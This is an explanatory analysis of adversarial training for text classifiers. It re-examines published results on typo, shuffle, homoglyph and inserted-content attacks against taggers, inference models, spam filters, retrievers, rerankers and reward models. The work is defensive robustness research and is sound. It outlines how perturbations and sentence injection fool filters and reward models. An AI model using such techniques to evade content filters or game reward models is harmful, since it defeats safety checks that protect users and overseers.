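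Another option is to weight attacks by damage, with more text for those that hurt the undefended model most. But a damaging attack may already be covered by training on a similar one. For some attacks, training on others is not enough. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which studies models that score texts, for example to rank search results, reports that training against targeted word and token swaps did not reliably protect them from content injection, where an attacker inserts extra material. Training on injection was the clearest way to resist it, but usually transferred less to the other attacks. An attack like that needs its own share of the mix, which leaves less training on attacks that help more widely.

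The tester also has to decide how many altered versions of each text to include. The pseudocode draws one attack and one level per text, which keeps the mix the same size as the original dataset. Including every version would give 24 copies of each tagging sentence, or 312,000 in all, and 27 copies of each inference pair, or nearly 15 million. One epoch would then take 24 or 27 times as long and repeat each text in different misspellings.

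A good compromise is to draw a new attack and level for each text at the start of every epoch. Over three epochs, the tagger would train on about 1,600 sentences for each combination of attack and level instead of 540, with no extra training computation. This works well for random attacks. Search-based attacks would again require extra computation to regenerate the texts every epoch, unless the tester generates a set of attacked texts once and draws from it.

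### The model to deploy

The n test models exist only to produce an estimate. Each was trained without one of the known attacks, and a real attacker may well use that attack. So after making the estimate, the defender should train one more model on the whole pool and deploy that one.

Salman and colleagues measured how much leaving known attacks out of training can weaken a spam filter. They trained one BERT model on two of their nine attacks and compared it with one trained on all nine. The gap was at most 2.3 points on five of the seven omitted attacks, 4.0 on reordered text, and 19.8 on homoglyphs. A defender could have avoided that last loss by training on the homoglyph attack, which was already available. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) likewise describes the protection from adversarial training as mostly confined to the attacks used in it, which is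 a reason to retrain whenever a new attack becomes known.

The leave-one-out scores come from models trained on n − 1 attacks, while the deployed model has trained on all n, so they measure its performance only indirectly. The deployed model should usually do about the same or slightly better against a new attack, but the extra attack can displace clean text or more useful examples from the training mix. The leave-one-out scores don't apply to attacks in the pool, because the deployed model has trained on them. The defender can measure its performance against those attacks by running each one on fresh test texts.

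To test the deployed model on an unfamiliar attack, the defender needs one that played no part in building the model, such as an attack published after training finished. After the test, that attack belongs in the next version's training mix.

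## How much leave-one-out training gains compared with matched training

Eger and Benz found that leave-one-out training made RoBERTa more resistant to unseen attacks on all three tasks, though matched training helped more. Their averages are in percentage points and cover every attack at the low, mid and high perturbation levels.

| Task | Matched | Leave-one-out | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
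| Tagging | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Inference | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Toxicity | 12 | 9 | 7 |

By these figures, leave-one-out training gains a quarter as much as matched training in tagging, half as much in inference and three quarters as much in toxicity classification. It also outperforms mismatched training on every task, which is a reason to train on several attacks when the next one is unknown. Eger and Benz call it "a robust alternative for unknown new attacks".

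These results are from 2020 and cover a single model and only random attacks. Bespalov and colleagues later ran a leave-one-out test with search-based attacks. Eger and Benz also give one score for each combination of model, attack and level, and don't measure how much it would change if they retrained the model.

The paper's appendix lists the individual scores. Averages recomputed from them match the printed ones for tagging and inference but are lower for toxicity. The individual scores also vary a great deal between attacks and levels.

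### The gain formula

Eger and Benz first divide the undefended model's score on attacked text by its score on clean text:

$$s^*(p) = \frac{s(p)}{s(0)}$$

Here $s(p)$ is the undefended model's score at perturbation level $p$, and $s(0)$ is its clean score. They then define the gain from a defence $\tau$ as

$$\Delta_\tau(p) = \frac{\sigma(p)}{s(0)} - s^*(p) = \frac{\sigma(p) - s(p)}{s(0)}$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the defended model's score on the same attacked text. The right-hand form shows that the formula is just the raw gain divided by the clean score. With intruders at the high level, for example, leave-one-out training raised inference accuracy from 34.70% to 61.07%, a raw gain of 26.37 points. Dividing by the clean score of 90.41% gives 29.2 points, which matches the "29pp" in their discussion of inference.

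The printed averages, however, appear to be raw gains. For inference, raw gains average 19.5 points with matched training and 9.6 with leave-one-out training, which round to the printed 20 and 10, whereas the formula would give 22 and 11. The paper's matrix of tagging gains also contains raw differences, although its caption refers to the formula.

All the gains below are in raw points. The choice doesn't affect the share of the matched gain, because the clean score cancels:

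$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{leave-one-out}}(p) - s(p)}{\sigma_{\text{matched}}(p) - s(p)}$$

Work on images has already used matched training as a yardstick. OpenAI proposed a metric, UAR, that compares a model's robustness to an attack with that of a model adversarially trained against the same attack.

### Tagging

Each cell below gives the leave-one-out gain first and the matched gain second.

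| Held-out attack | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 2.4 / 6.4 | 5.3 / 17.6 | 5.3 / 21.8 |
| Inner shuffle | 2.3 / 6.0 | 5.4 / 16.7 | 5.7 / 18.3 |
| Intruders | 6.1 / 11.3 | 10.7 / 41.5 | 1.3 / 62.8 |
| Vowel removal | 0.8 / 8.1 | 2.9 / 27.7 | 4.0 / 41.4 |
| Truncation | 1.4 / 6.0 | 3.8 / 15.9 | 4.3 / 17.9 |
| Keyboard typos | 2.7 / 5.1 | 6.2 / 11.0 | 5.5 / 22.0 |
| Natural typos | 2.8 / 3.2 | 6.9 / 15.6 | 6.7 / 16.7 |
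| Phonetic | −0.9 / 4.3 | −1.3 / 5.3 | −1.2 / 5.4 |
| Visual | 4.7 / 7.4 | 10.8 / 18.4 | 2.6 / 8.9 |
| Average | 2.5 / 6.4 | 5.6 / 18.9 | 3.8 / 23.9 |
| Share of the matched gain | 39% | 30% | 16% |

Each gain is a simple subtraction. For full shuffle at the high level, the undefended model scored 40.47% and the leave-one-out model 45.72%, a gain of 5.25 points. The average at the high level is

$$\frac{5.25 + 5.73 + 1.29 + 3.96 + 4.27 + 5.52 + 6.72 - 1.23 + 2.55}{9} = \frac{34.06}{9} \approx 3.8$$

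The nine matched gains at that level add up to 215.27 points and average 23.9, so the share is 34.06 / 215.27, or 16%.

Leave-one-out training achieves a smaller share of matched training's gain as the attacks get heavier, so it protects a tagger least where the undefended model does worst. At the high attack level, the undefended tagger averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with about 97% on clean text. Leave-one-out training raised the average under attack to 53.7%, and matched training raised it to 73.8%.

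Much of the fall in the share comes from two attacks, intruders and the visual attack, which both become much heavier between the mid and high levels. The leave-one-out gain against each was nearly 11 points at the mid level, but at the high level it was only 1.3 points against intruders and 2.6 points against the visual attack. Without these two attacks, the share falls more gently, from 29% at the low level to 27% at the mid level and 21% at the high level. The fall from 39% to 16% therefore doesn't represent a typical attack in the catalogue.

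The averaging method matters less. Dividing the average leave-one-out gain by the average matched gain gives more weight to attacks with large matched gains, such as intruders. Calculating the share for each attack and then averaging gives 38%, 29% and 18%.

The gain can also be measured by the share of the damage repaired, where damage is the undefended model's score on clean text minus its score on attacked text. For tagging, matched training repaired a little over half of the average damage at every level. Leave-one-out training repaired 21% at the low level, 17% at the mid level and 8% at the high level. Leave-one-out training is weak for tagging by this measure too, and Eger and Benz describe the improvements as "mild".

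### Inference

For inference, the averages below use only eight attacks, because the table of matched results has no scores for models trained on the other two, inner shuffle and the visual attack. The leave-one-out gain again comes before the matched gain.

| Held-out attack | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 2.7 / 12.7 | 11.8 / 32.9 | 13.4 / 38.6 |
| Inner shuffle | 7.8 / – | 15.7 / – | 17.0 / – |
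| Intruders | 8.3 / 9.9 | 22.7 / 30.4 | 26.4 / 46.1 |
| Vowel removal | 7.8 / 14.3 | 19.4 / 33.1 | 25.6 / 43.2 |
| Truncation | 4.7 / 8.3 | 9.1 / 14.7 | 9.6 / 15.4 |
| Segmentation | −0.7 / 3.0 | −0.6 / 10.0 | −6.3 / 17.3 |
| Keyboard typos | 3.5 / 9.7 | 10.5 / 22.8 | 17.7 / 35.7 |
| Natural typos | 2.8 / 9.2 | 7.5 / 19.9 | 11.1 / 27.8 |
| Phonetic | 0.1 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 4.7 | 2.5 / 6.4 |
| Visual | 17.7 / – | 13.5 / – | 5.9 / – |
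| Average of the eight shared attacks | 3.7 / 8.7 | 10.2 / 21.0 | 12.5 / 28.8 |
| Share of the matched gain | 42% | 49% | 43% |

Because of the missing scores, the printed averages cover slightly different sets of attacks. The leave-one-out average of 10 covers ten attacks, while the matched average of 20 can only cover eight. On the eight shared attacks, leave-one-out training gained 8.8 points and matched training gained 19.5, so leave-one-out training achieved 45% of the matched gain instead of about half. The difference is small, but the eight-attack comparison leaves out the visual attack, on which leave-one-out training had its largest gain at the low level.

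Unlike in tagging, the share of lost accuracy that leave-one-out training recovered here did not fall steadily as the perturbation level rose. At the high level, leave-one-out training raised average accuracy on the eight attacks from 54.8% to 67.3%, which recovered 35% of the loss, compared with 8% in tagging. Matched training raised average accuracy to 83.6%.

### The same attack on two tasks

The two tasks differ most on intruders at the high level.

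| Task | Guessing | Undefended | Leave-one-out | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | about 16% | 18.15% | 19.44% | 80.96% |
| Inference | about 33% | 34.70% | 61.07% | 80.76% |

The undefended model was close to guessing on both tasks, and matched training raised it to about 81% on both. Leave-one-out training achieved 57% of that gain in inference but only 2% in tagging. How well a defence transfers to unseen attacks therefore depends heavily on the task, and a single figure for it would be misleading.

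One likely reason is that a tagger must label each word, including the broken ones, whereas an inference model gives one label to a pair of sentences and can use whichever words it still recognises. The amount of training data may be another reason, since inference has 550,000 training texts and tagging only 13,000.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the task and the amount of data changed together. Repeating the inference experiment with 13,000 sentence pairs would help. The difference between the tasks would be the better explanation if the leave-one-out gain against intruders stayed large, and the amount of data would be the better one if the gain nearly disappeared.

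The mix may also have hurt tagging. Models trained on keyboard typos, vowel removal, truncation or the visual attack alone all scored between 22% and 30% on high-level intruders, while the model trained on a mix containing all four scored 19.44%. In inference, the mix did better against intruders than any single attack from it. Dividing a small dataset among eight attacks might leave too little text for each, which would fit the data explanation, but the attacks in the mix may also train the tagger in conflicting ways.

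### Attacks on which the training did harm

Leave-one-out training lowered the score in nine of the 87 combinations of task, attack and level. These losses occurred under only one attack in each task: phonetic in tagging, segmentation in inference and truncation in toxicity classification. An average over attacks does not show them, but they matter if an attacker can choose the attack that works best against the model.

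In tagging, leave-one-out training lowered accuracy on phonetically respelled text at every level, for instance from 90.62% to 89.74% at the low level and from 88.95% to 87.72% at the high level. Eger and Benz describe the performance as mostly unchanged, which is reasonable for losses of about one point. The model also lost 1.35 points on clean text. Since the phonetic attack leaves most words unchanged, the loss on attacked text is probably the general drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes, with no protection to offset it. Protection was possible, since matched training gained between 4.3 and 5.4 points against the same attack.

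The loss on segmentation in inference is more serious. At the low and mid levels, accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.6 points, less than the 1.4 points lost on clean text. These losses could also be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points with 10,000 test pairs. At the high level, accuracy fell from 69.14% to 62.83%, and neither the loss on clean text nor chance explains a drop of 6.3 points. Training on nine other attacks made the model worse at reading joined words, while matched training raised accuracy on them to 86.42%.

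On average for inference, the defence makes an unseen attack about ten points less effective, but having no defence would have been better against heavy segmentation.

### Scores on clean text

Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on clean text in tagging and inference. The table gives the average score over the models for each kind of training, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

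| Task | Undefended | Leave-one-out | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 96.7% | 95.6% (95.3–95.7) | 95.4% (95.0–96.1) |
| Inference | 90.4% | 89.0% (88.7–89.6) | 89.0% (87.5–90.2) |
| Toxicity (AUROC) | 93% | 96% (96–97) | 97% (96–98) |

Leave-one-out training, which uses a variety of attacks, lowered clean-text scores about as much as matched training did. The leave-one-out models' scores also varied less, as expected, because their training mixes were mostly the same. On the inference task, matched training on full shuffle lowered the clean score by almost three points, while matched training on the phonetic attack barely changed it.

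A loss of one point can still outweigh the benefit if most texts are clean. Suppose a share $q$ of incoming texts is attacked, the defence gains $g$ points on those texts and it loses $c$ points on the rest. Overall accuracy improves only if

$$q > \frac{c}{c + g}$$

In tagging, $c$ is about 1.05 and the average gain against unseen low-level attacks is 2.47, so the defence would raise overall accuracy only if more than 30% of texts were attacked. This threshold falls to 16% for mid-level attacks. In inference, it is 20% for low-level attacks and 11% for mid-level attacks.

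These thresholds apply to a defender who expects only new attacks. A deployed model will also meet attacks it has trained on, and its gain on those should be larger. Overall accuracy may also be the wrong goal if mistakes on attacked text do more harm than mistakes on clean text, as they may when someone is trying to get a threat past a filter.

In toxicity classification, the clean score rose from 0.93 to about 0.96, which Eger and Benz attribute to "the nature of the task". They also suggest that toxic comments already contain many typos and joined words. If so, training on altered text would prepare the model for the unaltered test comments as well.

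The undefended model may also have had room to improve for reasons unrelated to attacks. Eger and Benz report that the best entry in the public competition on this dataset reached 98.8%, compared with their 93%. Extra training or more varied training text might have raised the score without making the model more robust. Training a control model for the same number of steps on clean text would show how much of the rise came from the attacks.

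### Toxicity

The appendix gives toxicity scores to two decimal places, so each gain in the next table could be off by up to one point (0.01 AUROC). The table lists the leave-one-out gain first and the matched gain second.

| Held-out attack | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 5 / 4 | 7 / 9 | 12 / 16 |
| Inner shuffle | 4 / 5 | 8 / 11 | 8 / 12 |
| Intruders | 4 / 5 | 8 / 10 | 18 / 25 |
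| Vowel removal | 3 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 16 |
| Truncation | −6 / 7 | −1 / 13 | −1 / 14 |
| Segmentation | 3 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 6 |
| Keyboard typos | 3 / 4 | 6 / 7 | 8 / 11 |
| Natural typos | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| Phonetic | 3 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 6 |
| Visual | 7 / 7 | 21 / 26 | 27 / 37 |
| Average | 3.0 / 4.9 | 6.5 / 10.1 | 9.6 / 14.9 |
| Share of the matched gain | 61% | 64% | 64% |

Over all levels, the gains average 10.0 points for matched training, 6.4 for leave-one-out and 6.2 for mismatched, but the printed figures are 12, 9 and 7. Dividing by the clean score, as in the formula, would give 11, 7 and 7, which explains only the mismatched figure. Rounding in the individual scores probably doesn't explain the other two either, since rounding errors should mostly cancel out over 30 results.

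The difference between the printed and recomputed averages matters most when choosing whether to train on several attacks or one. Leave-one-out training is two points better than mismatched training in the printed averages, but the two are practically equal in the recomputed ones.

That near-tie depends on the truncation results, which look wrong. The leave-one-out model scored 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82 on truncated comments at the three levels, but 0.96 on clean ones. Every model trained on a single attack scored at least 0.93 on truncated comments. It would be surprising if training on nine attacks together worked so much worse than training on any one of them, especially since natural typos include missing letters. Eger and Benz note no overall benefit against truncation, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

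The error may affect the undefended model's scores as well as the leave-one-out scores. The undefended model scored 0.84 and 0.83 on truncated comments at the mid and high levels, almost the same as the leave-one-out model. A model trained only on the phonetic attack, which changes few words, scored 0.95 at both levels. Training on text that has hardly changed should not add 11 or 12 points against truncation, and in tagging it added nothing. Perhaps the undefended and leave-one-out models were tested on a different version of the truncated comments from the one used for the single-attack models. If so, the matched gain against truncation would be too high as well.

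It is safest to leave truncation out of the toxicity averages until someone reruns those tests. Without it, matched training gains 9.8 points, leave-one-out training 7.4 and mismatched training 5.9. Leave-one-out training again gains more than mismatched training, and achieves about 75% of the matched gain.

Some of that gain is probably not robustness, because the leave-one-out models also did about 3.1 points better on clean comments. Their scores against low-level phonetic respelling and segmentation rose from 0.93 to 0.96, the same increase as on clean text. After subtracting each method's average improvement on clean comments, leave-one-out training gains 4.3 points and matched training gains 6.3, so leave-one-out training achieves 68% of the matched gain. Including truncation lowers that share to 51%.

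The subtraction is crude, since an improvement on clean text may not fully carry over to attacked text. Still, leave-one-out training appears to achieve roughly half to three quarters of the gain from matched training in toxicity classification, a larger share than in either of the other tasks. The largest gains were against the visual attack, where the high-level score rose from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.75.

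### Other discrepancies in the paper

Several statements in the paper's text don't match the scores in its appendix:

- The text gives the largest matched gain in tagging as 40 points, against inner shuffle. In the appendix, the gain against inner shuffle is at most 18.3 points, and the largest gain is 62.8, against intruders.
- The text gives the leave-one-out gain against low-level intruders in toxicity as 11 points. The scores rise from 0.91 to 0.95, a gain of four.
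- According to the text, leave-one-out training helps tagging less against vowel removal at the high level than at the mid level. The scores give a larger gain at the high level, 4.0 points compared with 2.9.
- The clean tagging score is 96.95% in the main text and 96.65% in the appendix. The figures above use the appendix, and the other value would raise the clean-text cost in tagging from about 1.0 to 1.3 points.

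The mismatched tagging scores also probably contain a copying error. The model trained on natural typos scores 47.71% against both high-level intruders and high-level keyboard typos. The keyboard score is close to those of similar models, but no other mismatched model reached 30% against intruders. Correcting the intruder score would lower the mismatched average by only about a tenth of a point.

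None of these discrepancies changes the ranking of the three kinds of training in tagging or inference. The toxicity results are less certain, and the truncation tests for that task need to be rerun, which should be possible with the public code and data. The scores above come from the preprint, so anyone who reuses them should compare them with the tables in the version Eger and Benz published in conference proceedings in December 2020.

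## Which unseen attacks the training protects against, and why

Leave-one-out gains vary widely between attacks. Mismatched training helps explain why by showing which attacks prepare a model for a new one and which do harm.

### Transfer between attacks in tagging

Eger and Benz trained nine taggers, each on a single attack, and tested every tagger against all nine attacks. The table gives the gains in points at the mid level, recomputed from the individual scores. Columns are training attacks and rows are test attacks, so the diagonal shows matched training, where the two are the same.

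| Tested on | Full shuffle | Inner shuffle | Intruders | Vowel removal | Truncation | Keyboard | Natural | Phonetic | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 17.6 | −0.1 | −4.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| Inner shuffle | 3.7 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Intruders | −7.8 | −4.9 | 41.5 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 6.7 | −2.5 | 13.9 |
| Vowel removal | −4.8 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 27.7 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | −1.2 | 3.3 |
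| Truncation | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Keyboard typos | −1.9 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 4.7 | −1.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural typos | −0.3 | −2.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15.6 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| Phonetic | −2.4 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −2.2 | −1.0 | 5.3 | −1.4 |
| Visual | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 18.4 |

(The paper's own chart of these gains swaps the mid and high labels for full shuffle.)

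Eger and Benz see three groups in these results. The largest contains intruders, vowel removal, truncation, both kinds of typo and the visual attack, because training on any of them tends to protect against the rest. The two shuffles form the second group, and phonetic respelling is the only attack in the third.

Within the large group, training on one attack improved results against every other attack at the mid level. All 30 combinations show a gain, and the average is 5.0 points. The gains are uneven, since training on the visual attack added 13.9 points against intruders, while training on intruders added only half a point against natural typos. At the high level, the model trained on natural typos appears to gain 29.6 points against intruders, but that figure depends on the repeated 47.71% score, which is probably a copying error.

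In tagging, training on one shuffle attack does not protect especially well against the other. Training on full shuffle raised accuracy on inner shuffle by 3.7 points, but training on vowel removal raised it by 4.2. Training on inner shuffle barely changed accuracy on full shuffle.

The visual attack is unusual because almost any training helps against it. Across the three levels, training on a different attack improved 23 of the 24 results, and the exception was a quarter-point loss after training on intruders. Even phonetic training, which had no effect or did slight harm elsewhere, added about a point.

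Training on the wrong attack can also leave a tagger worse off than no defence. At the mid level, 27 of the 72 mismatched combinations lowered the score, and all 27 involve a shuffle or the phonetic attack. Many of these losses are small enough that a general drop in accuracy could account for them, since the single-attack taggers also lost between 0.6 and 1.6 points on clean text. But training on full shuffle lowered the score against intruders by 7.8 points, which is too much to explain this way. At the high level, this tagger scored 10.5% on intruders, compared with 18.2% for the undefended model and about 16% for guessing. Training on intruders also lowered accuracy on full shuffle by more than four points at the mid and high levels.

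### The same attacks in inference

In inference, training on either full shuffle or intruders mostly helped against the other. This suggests that the two attacks are not inherently incompatible, because if they were, training on one should hurt against the other on any task. The table compares gains at the high level.

| Trained on | Tested on | Tagging | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Intruders | −7.7 | 8.5 |
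| Intruders | Full shuffle | −4.4 | 4.4 |
| Full shuffle | Vowel removal | −4.4 | 28.5 |
| Full shuffle | Inner shuffle | 3.8 | 26.5 |
| Keyboard typos | Natural typos | 4.2 | 13.2 |

In the inference results, training on full shuffle strongly protected the model against inner shuffle. Whether the reverse holds is unknown, because the results include no model trained on inner shuffle. Training on full shuffle also protected against vowel removal better than training on any other single attack, although in tagging it made the model worse at handling vowel removal. Attack groupings based on tagging therefore can't reliably predict which attacks will protect against each other on a different task.

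In inference, training on full shuffle lowered accuracy on a different attack, heavy segmentation, which joins words together. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 50.9% after training on full shuffle and to 65.0% after training on intruders, but rose to 73.4% after training on keyboard typos. These results help explain why leave-one-out training, which included full shuffle and intruders, lost 6.3 points on heavy segmentation.

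### Spam filters trained on two attacks

Salman and colleagues trained BERT spam filters on two and on nine attacks, and their results also show which attacks protect against others. For the two-attack filter, they altered 10% of the spam in their training set (about 2,100 messages) by inserting letters or invisible characters, then added the altered messages to the full clean training set.

The table gives the share of spam that each filter caught. The gap is the nine-attack filter's score minus the two-attack filter's score.

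| Test | Undefended | Two attacks | Nine attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered spam | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
| Inserted letters (trained) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (trained) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | −4.1 |
| Inserted spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
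| Visible lookalikes | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the protection is "class-bounded", meaning it transfers almost fully to attacks of the same class but much less to attacks on the text's encoding. They put inserted, deleted and swapped letters, inserted spaces, visible lookalikes and replaced words in one class.

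The small gaps within this class are weaker evidence than they look, because the undefended filter already caught between 94% and 97% of spam altered by those five attacks. The visible attacks were light: they targeted only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, and a letter edit could change no more than one character in each. With 300 test messages, a gap of 0.3 points also amounts to a single message. (Some percentages in the paper are impossible with 300 messages and would fit 392, but the conclusion would be the same.)

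The two-attack filter gained 38.4 points against homoglyphs, which is 66% of the nine-attack filter's gain. Its share was also 66% on reordering but only 50% on inserted spaces. By this measure, a good deal of protection did transfer to homoglyphs, but the filter still misses a fifth of these messages, which is a serious weakness.

The boundary between the classes is also debatable. Invisible characters are an attack on the text's encoding, so the two-attack filter had trained on one encoding attack and still did poorly against homoglyphs. Replaced words also seem an odd fit for a class built around edits to letters.

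Some of the transfer may have a simpler explanation. All the altered messages in the training data were spam, so a filter could learn to treat strange characters as a sign of spam without recovering the words underneath. The nine-attack filter caught altered spam slightly more often than unaltered spam for every attack except invisible characters, which is weak evidence for this explanation. Running the same attacks on legitimate messages would help test it.

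The paper is inconsistent about where the altered spam used for training came from. According to a general passage, it came from the test set, but according to the description of the two-attack experiment, it came from the training set and did not overlap with the messages used to measure robustness.

### Edited text and inserted content

Spaces, typos and homoglyphs change existing text, but an attacker can also leave the original alone and add something to it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares these two types of attack on three kinds of model. A retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker orders them, and a reward model scores a chatbot's replies.

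The editing attacks take up to 512 search steps to try to make an irrelevant passage rank first, or a rejected reply outscore the preferred one. The simple version inserts, deletes and swaps letters or words. Another, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The sentence-injection attack adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage or reply, and succeeds if the score rises.

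Each cell below gives the average number of steps HotFlip needed, counting failed attacks as 512 steps, followed by the success rate of sentence injection. A robust model has a high first number and a low second one. All the training is at medium strength.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 31.2% | 62 / 21.1% | 94 / 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 20 / 29.5% | 106 / 23.0% | 176 / 1.79% |
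| HotFlip | 18 / 30.2% | 178 / 21.8% | 258 / 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 17 / 28.2% | 76 / 20.1% | 123 / 1.99% |
| Inserted content | 16 / 10.2% | 52 / 0.20% | 142 / 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 16 / 29.6% | 55 / 21.1% | 118 / 2.23% |
| Combined | 24 / 10.4% | 151 / 0.32% | 272 / 0.03% |

Embedding perturbations are small changes made during training to the token embeddings instead of the text. Neither training on these perturbations nor training on text edits reliably protected against inserted sentences. For instance, HotFlip training nearly tripled the number of steps needed to fool a reranker, but inserting sentences still worked about a fifth of the time.

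Stronger training doesn't solve sentence injection. Rerankers trained more strongly on simple edits tended to be more vulnerable to it (a rank correlation of 0.32 between training strength and injection success). For retrievers, stronger embedding perturbations consistently helped (a correlation of −0.58), but even the highest strength only reduced the injection success rate from 31.2% to 27.0%.

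Training on inserted content nearly eliminated successful sentence injections against rerankers and reward models. It was less consistent against HotFlip, which edits existing text. It did little for retrievers and made rerankers slightly easier to fool, but it protected reward models substantially, raising the number of steps HotFlip needed from 94 to 142, a larger increase than training on embedding perturbations produced.

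Combined training gave the best protection overall, but this result is mostly about attacks the model had seen in training. The training mix included simple edits, HotFlip swaps, embedding perturbations and inserted content, so it covered both attacks in the table.

None of the models were trained on one attack in the study, which replaces words with others that a language model predicts are plausible in context. Combined training raised the average number of steps this attack needed from 34 to 44 for retrievers, from 88 to 116 for rerankers and from 49 to 83 for reward models. With enough steps, the attack still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

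A single kind of training could do better on this unseen attack than the combined models if it was strong enough. At the highest strength, training on simple edits raised the figure to 46 for retrievers and 138 for rerankers, and HotFlip training raised it to 140 for reward models. The combined models used medium strengths, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. Still, it suggests that testers should vary the strength of training before crediting a gain to the variety of the mix.

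### Shared operations

The most obvious explanation for transfer is that training on one attack protects against another when both alter text in the same way. The experiments measure which attacks transfer, but this explanation is an inference.

The results for typos in the inference task fit this explanation well. Training on natural typos alone added 17.6 points against heavy keyboard typos, and training on the whole leave-one-out mix added 17.7. The gain from the mix could come almost entirely from its natural typos, some of which are keyboard slips. The results for sentence injection fit too, because adding a sentence has little in common with swapping tokens.

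A shared operation makes transfer more likely, but it is a poor guide to how much transfer will occur. Full shuffle was the best preparation for vowel removal in inference, although full shuffle keeps every letter and vowel removal deletes some. Intruders insert symbols, yet in tagging at the mid level the best preparation for them was the visual attack, which replaces letters. In the spam experiment, inserting a space had the lowest share of the possible gain among the seven held-out attacks, even though it is very similar to inserting a letter.

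### Similar tokens

A subword model processes text as tokens rather than letters, so attacks that look similar to a person may produce different tokens, and vice versa. This would explain the result for inserted spaces, since a space turns one word into two. It could also explain why visible lookalikes and homoglyphs behave so differently. BERT's training data would have included "@" often, but rarely a Cyrillic letter inside an English word.

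The explanation is conjecture for these attacks. Intruders and the visual attack both tend to break text into many tokens, which may explain why they transfer to each other, but Eger and Benz didn't compare the token sequences. Salman and colleagues likewise argue that homoglyphs resist transfer because they come from another script, but didn't test this directly.

The way a model represents text can change which attacks affect it. Belinkov and Bisk built a translation model that averages the embeddings of a word's letters, so shuffling the letters doesn't change how the word is represented. Without any training on scrambled words, it scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled French text by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A model that used letter order scored 42.5 on clean French but only 1.7 on fully scrambled words. Averaging the letters therefore protected against scrambling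 but lowered the score on clean text.

Researchers could test the token explanation without training new models. They could run each pair of Zéroe attacks on the same sentences, measure how much the resulting tokens overlap, and check whether the overlap predicts the 72 mismatched gains in tagging.

### General tolerance of noise

Training on damaged text might teach a model to rely less on any one word and more on the words it can still recognise. That would help against many attacks, including some that have nothing in common with the attack used in training.

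In toxicity classification, every model trained on a single attack did better against the visual attack than the undefended model did. The same was true in inference at the low and mid levels. Also in inference, a model trained only on keyboard typos improved against all nine other attacks at the mid and high levels. Averaged over all three levels, it gained 8.3 points on those attacks, compared with 9.5 for leave-one-out training on the same tests. In tagging, the average gains were 3.4 points for training on keyboard typos and 3.9 for leave-one-out training.

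Training on keyboard typos alone achieved almost 90% of the average gain from the mix. This comparison is biased in their favor because they were selected using the results, and a defender could not have known in advance that they would transfer best. Most other attacks transferred much less, so the mix may be valuable mainly because it avoids the risk of choosing a bad attack to train on.

General tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because training on shuffled letters made taggers worse against intruders and vowel removal, when it should have helped at least a little. The experiments also measure only the gains, not whether the models rely more on the surrounding words. Someone could test this by giving the models attacked words in isolation, which should remove any gain from context but leave any gain from recognising broken words.

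### Dilution and conflict

An attack in the training mix may help against the held-out attack but make little difference because of the other attacks in the mix. The useful attack may have too small a share of the training text (dilution), or the others may teach the model something harmful (conflict).

The tagging results fit one or both of these. Leave-one-out training beat training on the best single attack for seven of the nine held-out attacks at the low level, five at the mid level and two at the high level. Choosing the best single attack after seeing the results favours the single attacks at every level, so it doesn't explain the decline.

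Inference gives a clearer example of a model doing worse when trained on more attacks. Training on full shuffle alone gave 78.1% accuracy on heavy inner shuffle, while the leave-one-out model, whose mix included full shuffle, scored 68.5%. Similarly, the spam filter trained on two attacks caught 98.7% of messages with invisible characters, while the one trained on nine, which also included invisible characters, caught 94.6%, about the same as the undefended filter.

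Neither case shows whether dilution or conflict is the cause. Heavy segmentation is better evidence of conflict, because dilution can weaken a gain but shouldn't turn it into a loss. Full shuffle, intruders and vowel removal each lowered accuracy on joined words when Eger and Benz trained on them separately, and the mix lowered it too. The reason is unknown, but a model trained on shuffled letters may treat everything between two spaces as one scrambled word, even when it is two words joined together.

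Training on a mix of attacks does not necessarily weaken the protection. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the reward model trained on a mix withstood more HotFlip steps than the one trained specifically on HotFlip (272 compared with 258), but among rerankers the HotFlip-trained model withstood more (178 compared with 151).

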